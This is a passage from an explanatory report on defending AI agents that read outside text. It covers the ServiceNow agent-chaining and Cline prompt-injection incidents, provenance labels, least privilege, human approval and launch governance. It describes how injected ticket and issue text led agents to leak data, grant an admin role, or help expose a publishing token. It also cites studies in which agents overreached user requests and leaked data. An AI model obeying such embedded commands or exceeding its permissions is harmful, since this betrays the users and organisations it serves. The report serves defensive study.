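ServiceNow's AI agents can also pass work to one another, so an agent with few powers may be able to call on stronger ones. Aaron Costello, who found BodySnatcher, tested this as a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. He embedded a command in a ticket, and an administrator then started an agent that categorises tickets. That agent called on another that could edit records, and the contents of a restricted ticket appeared in Costello's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, according to AppOmni,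 an agent gave a malicious user the administrator role.

Three default settings made this possible. The standard models supported the feature that lets agents find each other, agents deployed in the same place automatically joined one team, and every newly published agent was visible to its teammates. The agents also ran with the permissions of whoever started them rather than those of the ticket's author. Unlike in BodySnatcher, where an outsider impersonated an administrator, the administrator here was genuine and had asked for something harmless.

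The Hacker News quotes Costello as saying in November 2025 that this "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under the default options. ServiceNow agreed that it had intended the behaviour and clarified its documentation. Costello's attack worked only when the tools ran without a person's confirmation. He recommends requiring that confirmation for each use of a powerful tool and putting agents with different duties in separate teams.

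Cato, Zenity and AppOmni all sell protection against these attacks, and they published demonstrations rather than measurements. The demonstrations date from 2025, and the newest models resist embedded commands much better, though this resistance would not help with the false claim in the £420 ticket.

### The unauthorised Cline release

The most thoroughly documented incident began in the GitHub project for Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort incoming issues, GitHub's name for tickets. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's own account of the incident. Any GitHub user could start the assistant by opening an issue, and the assistant could run shell commands, which let it run almost any program on the machine it was using.

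Cline had restricted the assistant in other respects, so it could read the project's code but not change it, and it ran on a temporary machine. But the sorting job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the nightly job that published new versions and held the credentials to do so. The nightly job used files from the cache without checking which job had put them there. Like the retailer's ticket, the cache let outside text affect material that the next program treated as internal.

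The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, lists three further dates on which he tried to reach the company, the last of which got him only a ticket number. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, later searched public GitHub archives for signs of an attacker. Together, the accounts give this sequence:

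| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts using the issue-sorting assistant | Rizwan |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately | Rizwan, Khan |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue containing an embedded command | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly publishing jobs fail in a suspicious way | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the assistant within 30 minutes | Rizwan |
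| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan they hold working Cline credentials | Khan |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials | Khan |
| 17 February | Somebody publishes an unauthorised version with a credential that still works | Rizwan |

Cline confirms that its assistant was vulnerable to embedded commands and that somebody used a compromised token, a credential for software, to publish the release. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have got from the assistant to the token, but doesn't claim that this attacker did. The evidence that this attacker took that route comes from people outside Cline. Khan saw traces in the failed nightly jobs of a tool he had published. He called the sorting assistant the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it.

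The issue Bargury found dates from almost two weeks before Khan went public. Its author seems to have copied the idea from Khan's test version of the project, which was public at the time. Bargury, who used an AI tool for the investigation, is highly confident that the same person stole the token. The archived issue is good evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show that the token left Cline's systems.

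Other accounts differ in how firmly they state that the thief got the token through the assistant. The Hacker News (2026) presents this as fact, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses "reportedly", and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. The inferred route is probably right, because the dates fit and none of these accounts offers another.

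Cline could still have prevented the release after 9 February. Removing the assistant did not disable the token that somebody had already taken, and Cline deleted the wrong token while replacing its credentials. It then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, even though the exposed one still worked. When Khan passed on the anonymous warning, Cline assured him that the old tokens no longer worked.

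The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the computer of anyone who installed or updated Cline's command-line tool. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in roughly eight hours. Automated build systems also download packages, so the number of people affected is unknown. Cline's more widely used code editor extensions were unaffected.

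Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly, since it can have full access to a computer and keep running in the background. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, rates the overall impact as low because the installation did not start the background program. Cline also found no malicious code. But whoever held the token could have shipped malware instead, so the low impact was largely the attacker's choice.

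Cline had told Khan that a maintainer must approve each production release. The attacker bypassed that approval by using the token to publish directly to npm, the registry that distributes the package. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, noticed within 14 minutes that the version lacked a provenance attestation, a cryptographic record linking a package to its source code and the job that built it. Likhith reports that earlier releases had attestations, whereas Rizwan says Cline's packages "now include" them, starting with the next version. Either way, npm accepted a release without one because it required only the token. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

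### Labelling the origin of each field

The retailer can keep the provenance of the £420 claim by storing an origin beside each field of the ticket. Ordinary software should set the origin when it fills in the field, because a model could get it wrong. The ticket might then look like this:

| Field | Value | Origin | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer number | The authenticated sender's | Mail software | Finding the account |
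| Order number | As quoted in the email | Outsider, matched to this customer's orders | Finding the order |
| Price paid | £455 | Order record | Calculating a refund |
| Amount requested | £420 | Outsider | Showing what the sender wants |
| Approval | "A supervisor agreed" | Outsider | None until the approvals log confirms it |
| Category | Refund above the limit | Assistant, after reading the email | Choosing a queue |

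The payments team's software can then use the price and disregard the approval without judging whether the story is plausible. When a connector copies a ticket from Zendesk to Jira, it should also copy the origin labels, and Jira should treat any field without a label as outside text. Different teams may run the two systems and the connector, so each can easily assume that another is preserving the labels.

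GitHub has built something similar into Agentic Workflows, its product for running AI agents on software projects. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how the product ranks issues, comments and code by their author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed them. Code that maintainers have merged ranks highest, followed by text from project members, then outside contributors, and finally people with no history in the project. Each agent has a minimum level, and ordinary software removes anything below that level before the model reads it.

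On public projects, the default is to admit only text from members, which would have kept a stranger's issue away from Cline's assistant. But the assistant was meant to sort strangers' issues, so the default would also have blocked most of its work. The retailer can't filter out its customers either. It needs labels that restrict what software does with a text, even when the software has to read it.

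GitHub's system can also lose track of who wrote a text, as happened with the £420 ticket. GitHub assigns the members' level to everything in a private project, presumably because only people with access can write there. If a connector copies support emails into a private project, a stranger's words get the members' level too, because the label reflects where the text is stored rather than who wrote it.

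Maintainers can conveniently raise an issue's level by tagging it as reviewed, but the tag covers the whole issue. If one of the retailer's supervisors tagged the £420 ticket because she had checked the order number, she would also be vouching for the claim about the refund. She should endorse individual fields instead.

GitHub Next bases the labels on information-flow control, which FIDES applies inside a single assistant. An assistant may read a record only if the record has every integrity tag the assistant has, and may write to it only if the assistant has every integrity tag the record has. An assistant that reads strangers' emails has no integrity tags, so it can read any record but write only to records that also have none. It therefore can't create a ticket with the tag "approved by a supervisor", whatever an email contains.

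Secrecy tags follow the reverse rule. An agent may read a record only if S(*r*) ⊆ S(*a*) and write to it only if S(*r*) ⊇ S(*a*). In Cato's test, the engineer's assistant would have needed the tag "internal" to read the company's data, and could not then have written to a ticket without that tag. When GitHub Next described its system, the system recorded secrecy tags but did not yet block such writes. Secrecy tags would have mattered in a test that the security company Noma disclosed in July 2026. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a vendor's guide, a public issue steered a GitHub workflow that could read private projects and comment publicly.

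### Fewer permissions for programs that read tickets

Origin labels also let a program give up some of its permissions when it opens outside text. Under the rule that David C quotes, the assistant in Cato's test would have kept only the permissions that the engineer shared with the ticket's author:

Priv(engineer) ∩ Priv(ticket's author)

An assistant with only the permissions of the ticket's author could summarise the ticket and reply to it, because the author can see it and comment on it, but could not open internal documents. ServiceNow's agents instead used an administrator's permissions to handle a ticket from a user who had few.

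The engineer may find such an assistant disappointing, because she probably wanted it to look up the answer in those documents. Willison argues that this kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, and that removing any one prevents it. A customer's ticket supplies the untrusted content and, if the customer can read replies on it, the way out. The retailer could therefore let the assistant read internal documents but write only to a notes field that customers cannot see. The notes should keep the outside label, in case another program reads them.

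An assistant that sorts tickets needs even less access. It can choose a category and an urgency from fixed lists, and ordinary software can enter the choices. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* explains that a developer must declare every kind of change an agent may make, and the system blocks the rest. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) adds that agents should hold no secrets and that the system should vet everything they write. After its incident, Cline says any future automation of this sort will be read-only, with no shell access.

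The description "only classifies" is accurate only if the assistant can affect nothing except a ticket's category. ServiceNow's categorising agent could call on another agent that edited records. Cline's assistant had no permission to change the code, but it could run programs in an environment with a shared cache. The category itself can also do harm if another program acts on it. If the payment system automatically pays every ticket in a queue named "approved refunds", an assistant that puts a ticket in that queue is in effect approving the refund.

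### Summaries that mix inside and outside text

Labels work well while each field has one origin. But busy staff want a summary, and the assistant might write that the customer returned the order on 3 March, paid £455, has a new card and is due £420 under a supervisor's approval. This presents all four claims as equally reliable, although the return date comes from the warehouse, the price from the order record and the other two from the sender.

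If the retailer trusts a summary only as much as its least trustworthy source, the summary counts as outside text. That is safe, but software must then ignore the warehouse's date along with the sender's claim. Almost every summary of a customer's ticket will also carry a warning, and staff will soon stop noticing it. If the retailer instead labels the summary by its author, the assistant, software will treat the supervisor's supposed approval as an internal fact.

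The assistant could label the source of each statement, but those labels would come from a model that had just read the hostile text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacks succeeded largely because assistants misidentified the source of the text they were reading. Ordinary software can reliably label a value it copies from a database, but a model's paraphrase of several sources doesn't show which words came from which source.

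The retailer can avoid the problem by using summaries only for people to read, never as input to a program that can act. If the payment system needs the return date, it should look it up in the warehouse's records. Summaries of summaries have the same problem. A monthly report that counts tickets mentioning a supervisor's approval may persuade a manager that supervisors often allow refunds above the limit, even though some of those approvals never happened.

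Staff also need the original message, stored where neither the sender nor the assistant can edit it. Bargury found that whoever opened the hostile issue on Cline's project closed it about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error". The issue is no longer on GitHub, and he recovered the original wording only from a public archive. If the retailer attaches the unedited email to the £420 ticket, a payments clerk who opens it can see that the claim of a supervisor's approval came from the sender.

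## The case for a person approving each action

In action approval, a person decides on one proposed action before it takes effect. For example, a payments clerk who doubts the £420 claim can phone the supervisor. If the supervisor remembers agreeing to the refund, the clerk logs the approval and pays the customer. Otherwise, she refuses.

Phoning to check a request matters more than the clerk's judgement of the email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument applies to people as well as models, so a clerk who only reads the message can't tell an honest customer from a liar. Calling a number from the staff directory gives her evidence that the sender doesn't control. An approvals log supplies similar evidence, but only if somebody has filled it in, whereas the clerk can still help a customer whose supervisor forgot to.

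A person who approves each refund can notice things that no rule covers, such as a complaint about a kettle that quotes an order for curtains, and ask the customer about them. She is also accountable for her decision. The retailer can ask why she approved a refund, and a customer she refused can ask her to reconsider.

### Who asks for it

OpenAI's advice on agents lists large refunds among the actions a person should oversee, and Costello wanted ServiceNow's customers to require confirmation for each use of a powerful tool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for replacing most approval prompts in the company's coding assistant with an automated check. But for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, it says "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself".

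Lawmakers also rely on human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard behind every regime it covers, including the human intervention in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation and the oversight in Article 14 of its AI Act. Article 22 applies to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Neither article requires a person to approve every refund.

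Article 14 also addresses automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Providers have to enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of this tendency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the article doesn't mention the opposite error, overruling correct outputs, so providers may design systems that encourage reviewers to make it. At a refund desk, much of the harm would fall on honest customers who are wrongly refused refunds.

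### How well people review a machine's suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms alongside a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the product and made it wrong far more often than a useful one would be, so these percentages can't be applied to a refund desk. But the readers were professionals doing a familiar task, and even the very experienced ones got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

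Other evidence is more favourable to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had tested experts on tasks from their own work, while several of the nine had used paid online workers with no stake in the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. A payments clerk should therefore do better than a volunteer, though the mammogram study is a reason not to rely on this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

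How often reviewers catch errors also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors such as confused digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A clerk approving refunds faces the first kind of error when the assistant proposes £420 for a customer who asked for £42, and the last kind when the amount is right but the refund policy forbids paying it to a new card.

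Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other participants, but also fewer correct ones, so they were no less accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. If the retailer mainly wants its clerks to catch more bad refunds, it should make refusing a refund as easy as approving one, and it shouldn't expect a bonus to help much.

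### What people do with approval prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. The same users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. The high approval rate could also simply mean that users are right, since most prompts are probably for safe commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

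Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have blocked 89.6%.

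The result is convenient for a company that was about to remove the prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary developer. And software does well when the command itself contains everything needed to recognise the danger, as it did here. Unlike the command, the text of the £420 request doesn't show whether the supervisor approved it, so the clerk has an advantage because she can find out.

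Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 such actions, or 40.3%. Thirty of those were a harmless call to the airport, and the rate falls to 32.4% if that call is excluded. Requiring approval for each action still blocked more overreach (59.6%) than having a model decide which actions to show participants (53.9%) or having participants write standing rules first (39.6%). Most of these rules were set to "ask", and the participants who wrote them then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

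Some people turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports about AI agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files; some reports fall into both groups. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. The retailer's clerk approving the assistant's first 500 refunds is therefore poor evidence that the assistant no longer needs her review.

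### Two minutes per refund

If the clerk spends two minutes on each of the day's 200 refund requests, she needs 400 minutes, most of a working day. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, she will see one every five days on average, after about 33 hours of reviewing. At £15 an hour, those 33 hours cost the retailer £500. If the fraudulent request is within the £50 limit, catching it saves at most £50.

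The retailer can send the reviewer only the refunds that are most likely to be fraudulent or would do the most damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this kind of approval gate. Software judges each action by its reversibility and impact, then blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and passes the rest to a person.

Suppose that over 50 days the retailer receives 10,000 refund requests, ten of them fraudulent. The table divides these requests using invented but plausible figures. Store credit counts as reversible because the retailer can cancel it until the customer spends it.

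| Refunds the clerk reviews | Number a day | Minutes a day | Days between frauds | Refunds reviewed per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 400 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Irreversible (to a card or bank account) | 120 | 240 | 5.6 | 667 |
| Above £50 | 20 | 40 | 8.3 | 167 |
| To a payee other than the original one | 4 | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| Above £50 or to a changed payee | 22 | 44 | 6.3 | 138 |

With any threshold, more days pass between the frauds the clerk sees, because some no longer reach her. But she also reads fewer honest requests before each fraud, which probably matters more for her attention. If she reviewed all 200 requests a day, she would pass her fiftieth decision before the end of the morning, and by their fiftieth decision Anthropic's testers were catching about 5% of dangerous commands. With 22 requests a day, she would never reach fifty. If the retailer still gave her 400 minutes,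 she could spend 18 minutes on each request, enough to phone a supervisor and wait for him to call back.

Under the last rule, two of the ten frauds go unreviewed, and only the payment system's caps limit what they cost. More frauds will go unreviewed once senders learn the threshold and start asking for £49. The changed-payee test is harder to avoid, since a thief gains little from a refund that goes back to the customer's own card. The clerk should also see any change to an account's email address that the customer can't confirm from contact details already on file.

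The retailer can make more refunds reversible by holding them for a few hours before payment. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the assistant more often when something looks wrong. A clerk can supervise refunds this way only if there is time to stop a refund before it is paid.

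An attacker can also try to tire the clerk out by sending hundreds of requests that all need review. The retailer should let the queue grow, even though honest customers will wait longer, and never pay a request automatically just because it has waited too long. It can measure how well its clerks catch fraud by occasionally inserting a fraudulent request that can't lead to a payment. Without such tests, the retailer may receive one real fraudulent request a week and know about it only if somebody catches it.

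### What the approver needs to see

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the approval screen matters. In their main example, a user tells an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the assistant to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

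Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 960 decisions on requests like this one. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
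| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last change to the screen only reorganised that information and may have had no effect on unsafe approvals, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

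With the best screen, volunteers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused about a seventh of the legitimate ones. At those rates, a clerk reviewing 1,000 refund requests, one of them fraudulent, would have a 76% chance of stopping the fraud and would turn away about 142 honest customers. Real clerks would probably refuse far fewer, because half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe. The retailer can reduce the harm further by letting the clerk hold a refund and ask a question before deciding.

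Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the original restriction word for word, the exact action that will run, its combined effect, and the evidence for each statement. For the £420 refund, the clerk needs to see:

- **The original message**, unedited, with the result of the sender checks.
- **The source of each claim.** The order record supplies the price, while the new card and the supervisor's approval come only from the sender.
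- **The record that confirms it.** The log contains no approval for this order, and the screen gives the supervisor's number from the staff directory.
- **The effect.** The payment system will send £420 to a card that did not pay for the order, and the retailer probably won't be able to get it back.

A reviewer who sees only the assistant's summary may be judging text that the sender influenced. The payment system should supply the refund amount and the card, and require a new approval if either changes after the reviewer approves the refund.

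### The nearest person

If the clerk approves the £420 and the supervisor never agreed to it, the log will show the clerk's name beside the payment. Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people in this position tend to take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

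One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

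The operator whose job most resembles the clerk's is the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She was supposed to watch a system that usually worked and take over when it didn't. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. She may have been looking at her phone, which would be a failing, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

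Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer, partly because the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. An approver is more exposed to blame than those technicians because her job is to notice problems, and her employer can say that it had a human check and the human failed.

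This is a strong objection to using approval to shift blame, but a weaker one to approval itself. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises an account of meaningful human control that requires an outcome to be traceable to a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. A clerk meets that condition if she has the time and information to check each action and the power to refuse it.

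Suppose she has 22 refunds to review, the screen shows that the only evidence of the supervisor's approval is the sender's claim, and nobody minds if she holds the payment until tomorrow. If she approves the £420 without phoning him, she has made a mistake, and it is fair to hold her responsible. Now suppose she has 200 refunds, a screen that shows "approved by supervisor", and a manager who asks about every refund she delays. She would approve the same payment, but the people who chose the screen and set her workload would be more responsible than she would.

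## Who should authorise the automation before it runs

Somebody at the retailer has to decide which refunds the clerk will review, what her screen will show and how many requests she will get in a day. These choices are part of launch approval, the advance decision about whether an automation may run and within what limits. While a clerk who approves a refund is responsible for that one payment, whoever approves the launch is responsible for everything the assistant does afterwards. If the clerk reviews only 22 of 200 requests a day, that includes how the assistant handles the 178 she never sees.

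### Why one signature is not enough

The head of customer support and the head of payments may each know too little to authorise the automation alone. The head of customer support seems the natural person to sign, because her team is the operator that connected the assistant to the inbox. She has watched it answer test emails and knows which mailboxes it reads, but she may not know that the payment system accepts refunds to a card that didn't pay for the order. The head of payments, as workflow owner, knows this but may assume that somebody verifies every sender before the assistant reads a message. Either could sign in good faith and the £420 would still go out, because the danger comes from connecting the two systems.

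Other staff have to judge risks that neither manager is well placed to assess. Finance has to say how much the retailer can afford to lose in a day. Security staff need to find out what else the assistant's login can open and how quickly they could disable that login. Data-protection staff need to know which customer records the model reads, whether the vendor keeps copies, and how a customer can challenge a refusal.

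Each person who authorises the automation should sign for a specific item, such as finance for the caps and security for the login, because five signatures can be worse than one if everyone assumes someone else did the checking. A refusal on any item should stop the launch. In a small shop, the owner may handle both finance and data protection, but the shop still needs two approvers if it can manage them, one who wants faster refunds and one who answers for the money.

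COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that each AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint body of five accounting, finance and auditing associations. COSO also suggests that a committee from legal, compliance, IT, risk and business teams approve high-impact uses. Such a committee can settle a disagreement between support and payments, but it can't replace the two managers because its members are unlikely to know how the refund function treats a replaced card.

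### Who may set the refund cap

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both make a risky change and approve it. Whoever benefits from faster refund handling should not set the refund cap alone.

Suppose the head of support wants to raise the cap on unreviewed refunds from £50 to £100. The clerk currently reviews 20 refunds a day above £50, and ten of them are for £100 or less. At two minutes each, the higher cap would save 20 minutes of her time a day, or £5 in wages, and those customers would get their money sooner. But one fraudulent £100 refund that the clerk would have caught would cancel out 20 days of saved wages.

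On wages alone, the higher cap therefore breaks even if one in 200 of these refunds is fraudulent and the clerk would have caught every fraud. In the retailer's figures, about one in 167 refunds above £50 is fraudulent. At that rate, the change would produce a small net loss if the clerk would have caught every fraud, but a small net saving if she would have caught only three-quarters. Finance can estimate the fraud rate, but the retailer knows the clerk's catch rate only if it tests her. The head of support should be able to propose a cap, but payments and finance should set it, because she sees the shorter queue every day while the losses appear in somebody else's accounts.

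Separating the duties also guards against fraud by employees, because someone who can raise the refund cap alone can write to the inbox as a customer and collect the refund.

COSO gives the example of an assistant that matches accounting entries and posts them automatically when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a record of the change and a check of sample entries afterwards. COSO also warns of "threshold creep", in which a limit gradually loosens until the software handles too much by itself. Five successive increases of 20% would take the retailer's cap from £50 to about £124, though no single increase looks alarming. The approvers should therefore see the original cap and every increase since.

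COSO recommends judging managers on accuracy, safety and compliance as well as on how widely their teams adopt AI. If the head of support's bonus depends only on response times, she will keep asking for a higher cap, and the payments team will have to keep refusing.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply separation of duties to agents, assigning coordinating, reading and acting to different agents. This limits the damage from one hijacked agent but doesn't restrain a manager who configures all three, so the retailer also needs to separate duties among its staff.

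### Whose login the assistant uses

An assistant can act under the requester's login, its builder's login, or its own service account. The requester's login suits an internal help desk, but a retailer's customers have no login to its payment system, so an assistant that issues refunds must use one of the other two.

Copilot Studio makes it easy for an agent to use its builder's login. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains that builders, whom Microsoft calls makers, see a warning about the agent using their credentials before they publish an agent that events can start. A builder in a hurry can easily click past the warning, and the payments team, which also needs to know, doesn't see it. Maester's *AI agents should avoid using author (maker) authentication for tools*, a community-written security test, advises against using the maker's login because the agent then has all of the maker's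 permissions whoever is talking to it, which bypasses separation of duties. If the retailer's builder can both request refunds and record approvals in the log, so can the assistant.

Microsoft also documents a setting that lets administrators forbid maker credentials, although its July roadmap entry, *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), still lists the feature as in development. With the setting on, a user must be signed in whenever the agent calls a tool, so agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event fail. This would block the retailer's refund assistant, since no employee is signed in when a customer's email arrives.

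As an alternative, Microsoft is introducing triggers that run in the background with an end user's credentials, in public preview from 30 July 2026, according to a notice reposted by the IT company itelio. Existing triggers built with Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow tool, will continue to work as before. The end users are people with whom the maker shares the agent, so a stranger's email would still trigger actions under someone else's authority, though the payment log might show the clerk's name instead of the maker's.

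A service account avoids this confusion, because the log records that the assistant made the request and the payment system can attach a cap to that login. But service accounts often have far more access than they need. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON conference, Beede reports a month of authorised attacks on two assistants in everyday use on the workplace messaging service Slack, one for IT and security questions and one for developers. Both acted through over-privileged service accounts rather than with the permissions of the employee asking. In conversations with several participants, an assistant also leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Beede got one assistant to post a complete phishing message in a channel that all staff could read.

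Two assistants are too few to establish how common these faults are, but the faults show why a security reviewer should ask what the service account can do, as well as whether the assistant has one. The retailer's account needs permission to look up orders, request refunds and open tickets, but not to read other customers' mail, raise its own cap or write to the approvals log.

The account also shouldn't be shared with other software. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. It warns against long-lived keys because they don't prove who is using them. If a developer copies the refund assistant's key into a second assistant, the payment system will treat both as the one the retailer approved. Credentials that expire quickly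 and work only for the program that received them make this much harder.

A login also needs people who are accountable for it. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes two such roles in Entra Agent ID, the company's system for managing agents' identities. Owners are technical administrators, while sponsors are business owners accountable for the agent's purpose, its access reviews and decisions about whether to keep it. Microsoft requires a sponsor when somebody creates an agent identity, so someone is responsible for the agent from the start, which is an improvement on an unnamed service account.

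The sponsor can be a group, however, and Microsoft (2026) planned in May to support more types of group. A group can still act when one member resigns or is on holiday, but each member may leave an access review to the others. The retailer should name one person and a deputy. More importantly, the owner and sponsor could both work in customer support, so filling in the two fields does not show that the payments team has agreed to anything.

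### What the guidance asks for

None of the main guidance published in 2026 is legally binding on the retailer. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes the framework launched on 22 January as guidance for organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, also word their guidance as recommendations.

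NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published on 5 February, describes a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, summarises the comments and invites more. The centre has not yet drafted a project description. NIST therefore has no standard for AI agents yet, so a vendor cannot accurately claim to comply with one.

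KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) describes COSO's publication on generative AI as voluntary guidance on applying COSO's formal frameworks, which set authoritative expectations for internal control. But if a company's management relies on an AI system's output as evidence that a control over financial reporting works, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other such control, including a record of the prompt, configuration and model version. If a retailer uses the assistant's records to support its accounts, its auditor may ask for these details.

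The documents broadly agree that people must be accountable, but some specify which people more precisely than others. JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* summarises the framework as requiring clearly allocated responsibilities and approval checkpoints. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. COSO comes closest to the retailer's problem because it asks for a named owner and for someone other than the person who configures the AI to approve or review its output.

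Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026) reports that Singapore wants organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, whether they built the agent or bought it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend granting only the permissions that the approved tasks require and increasing autonomy in stages. This advice is sensible, but a retailer could follow all of it and still not know whether its refund cap should be £50 or £100, because that depends on its own refunds and losses.

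### The retailer's approval record

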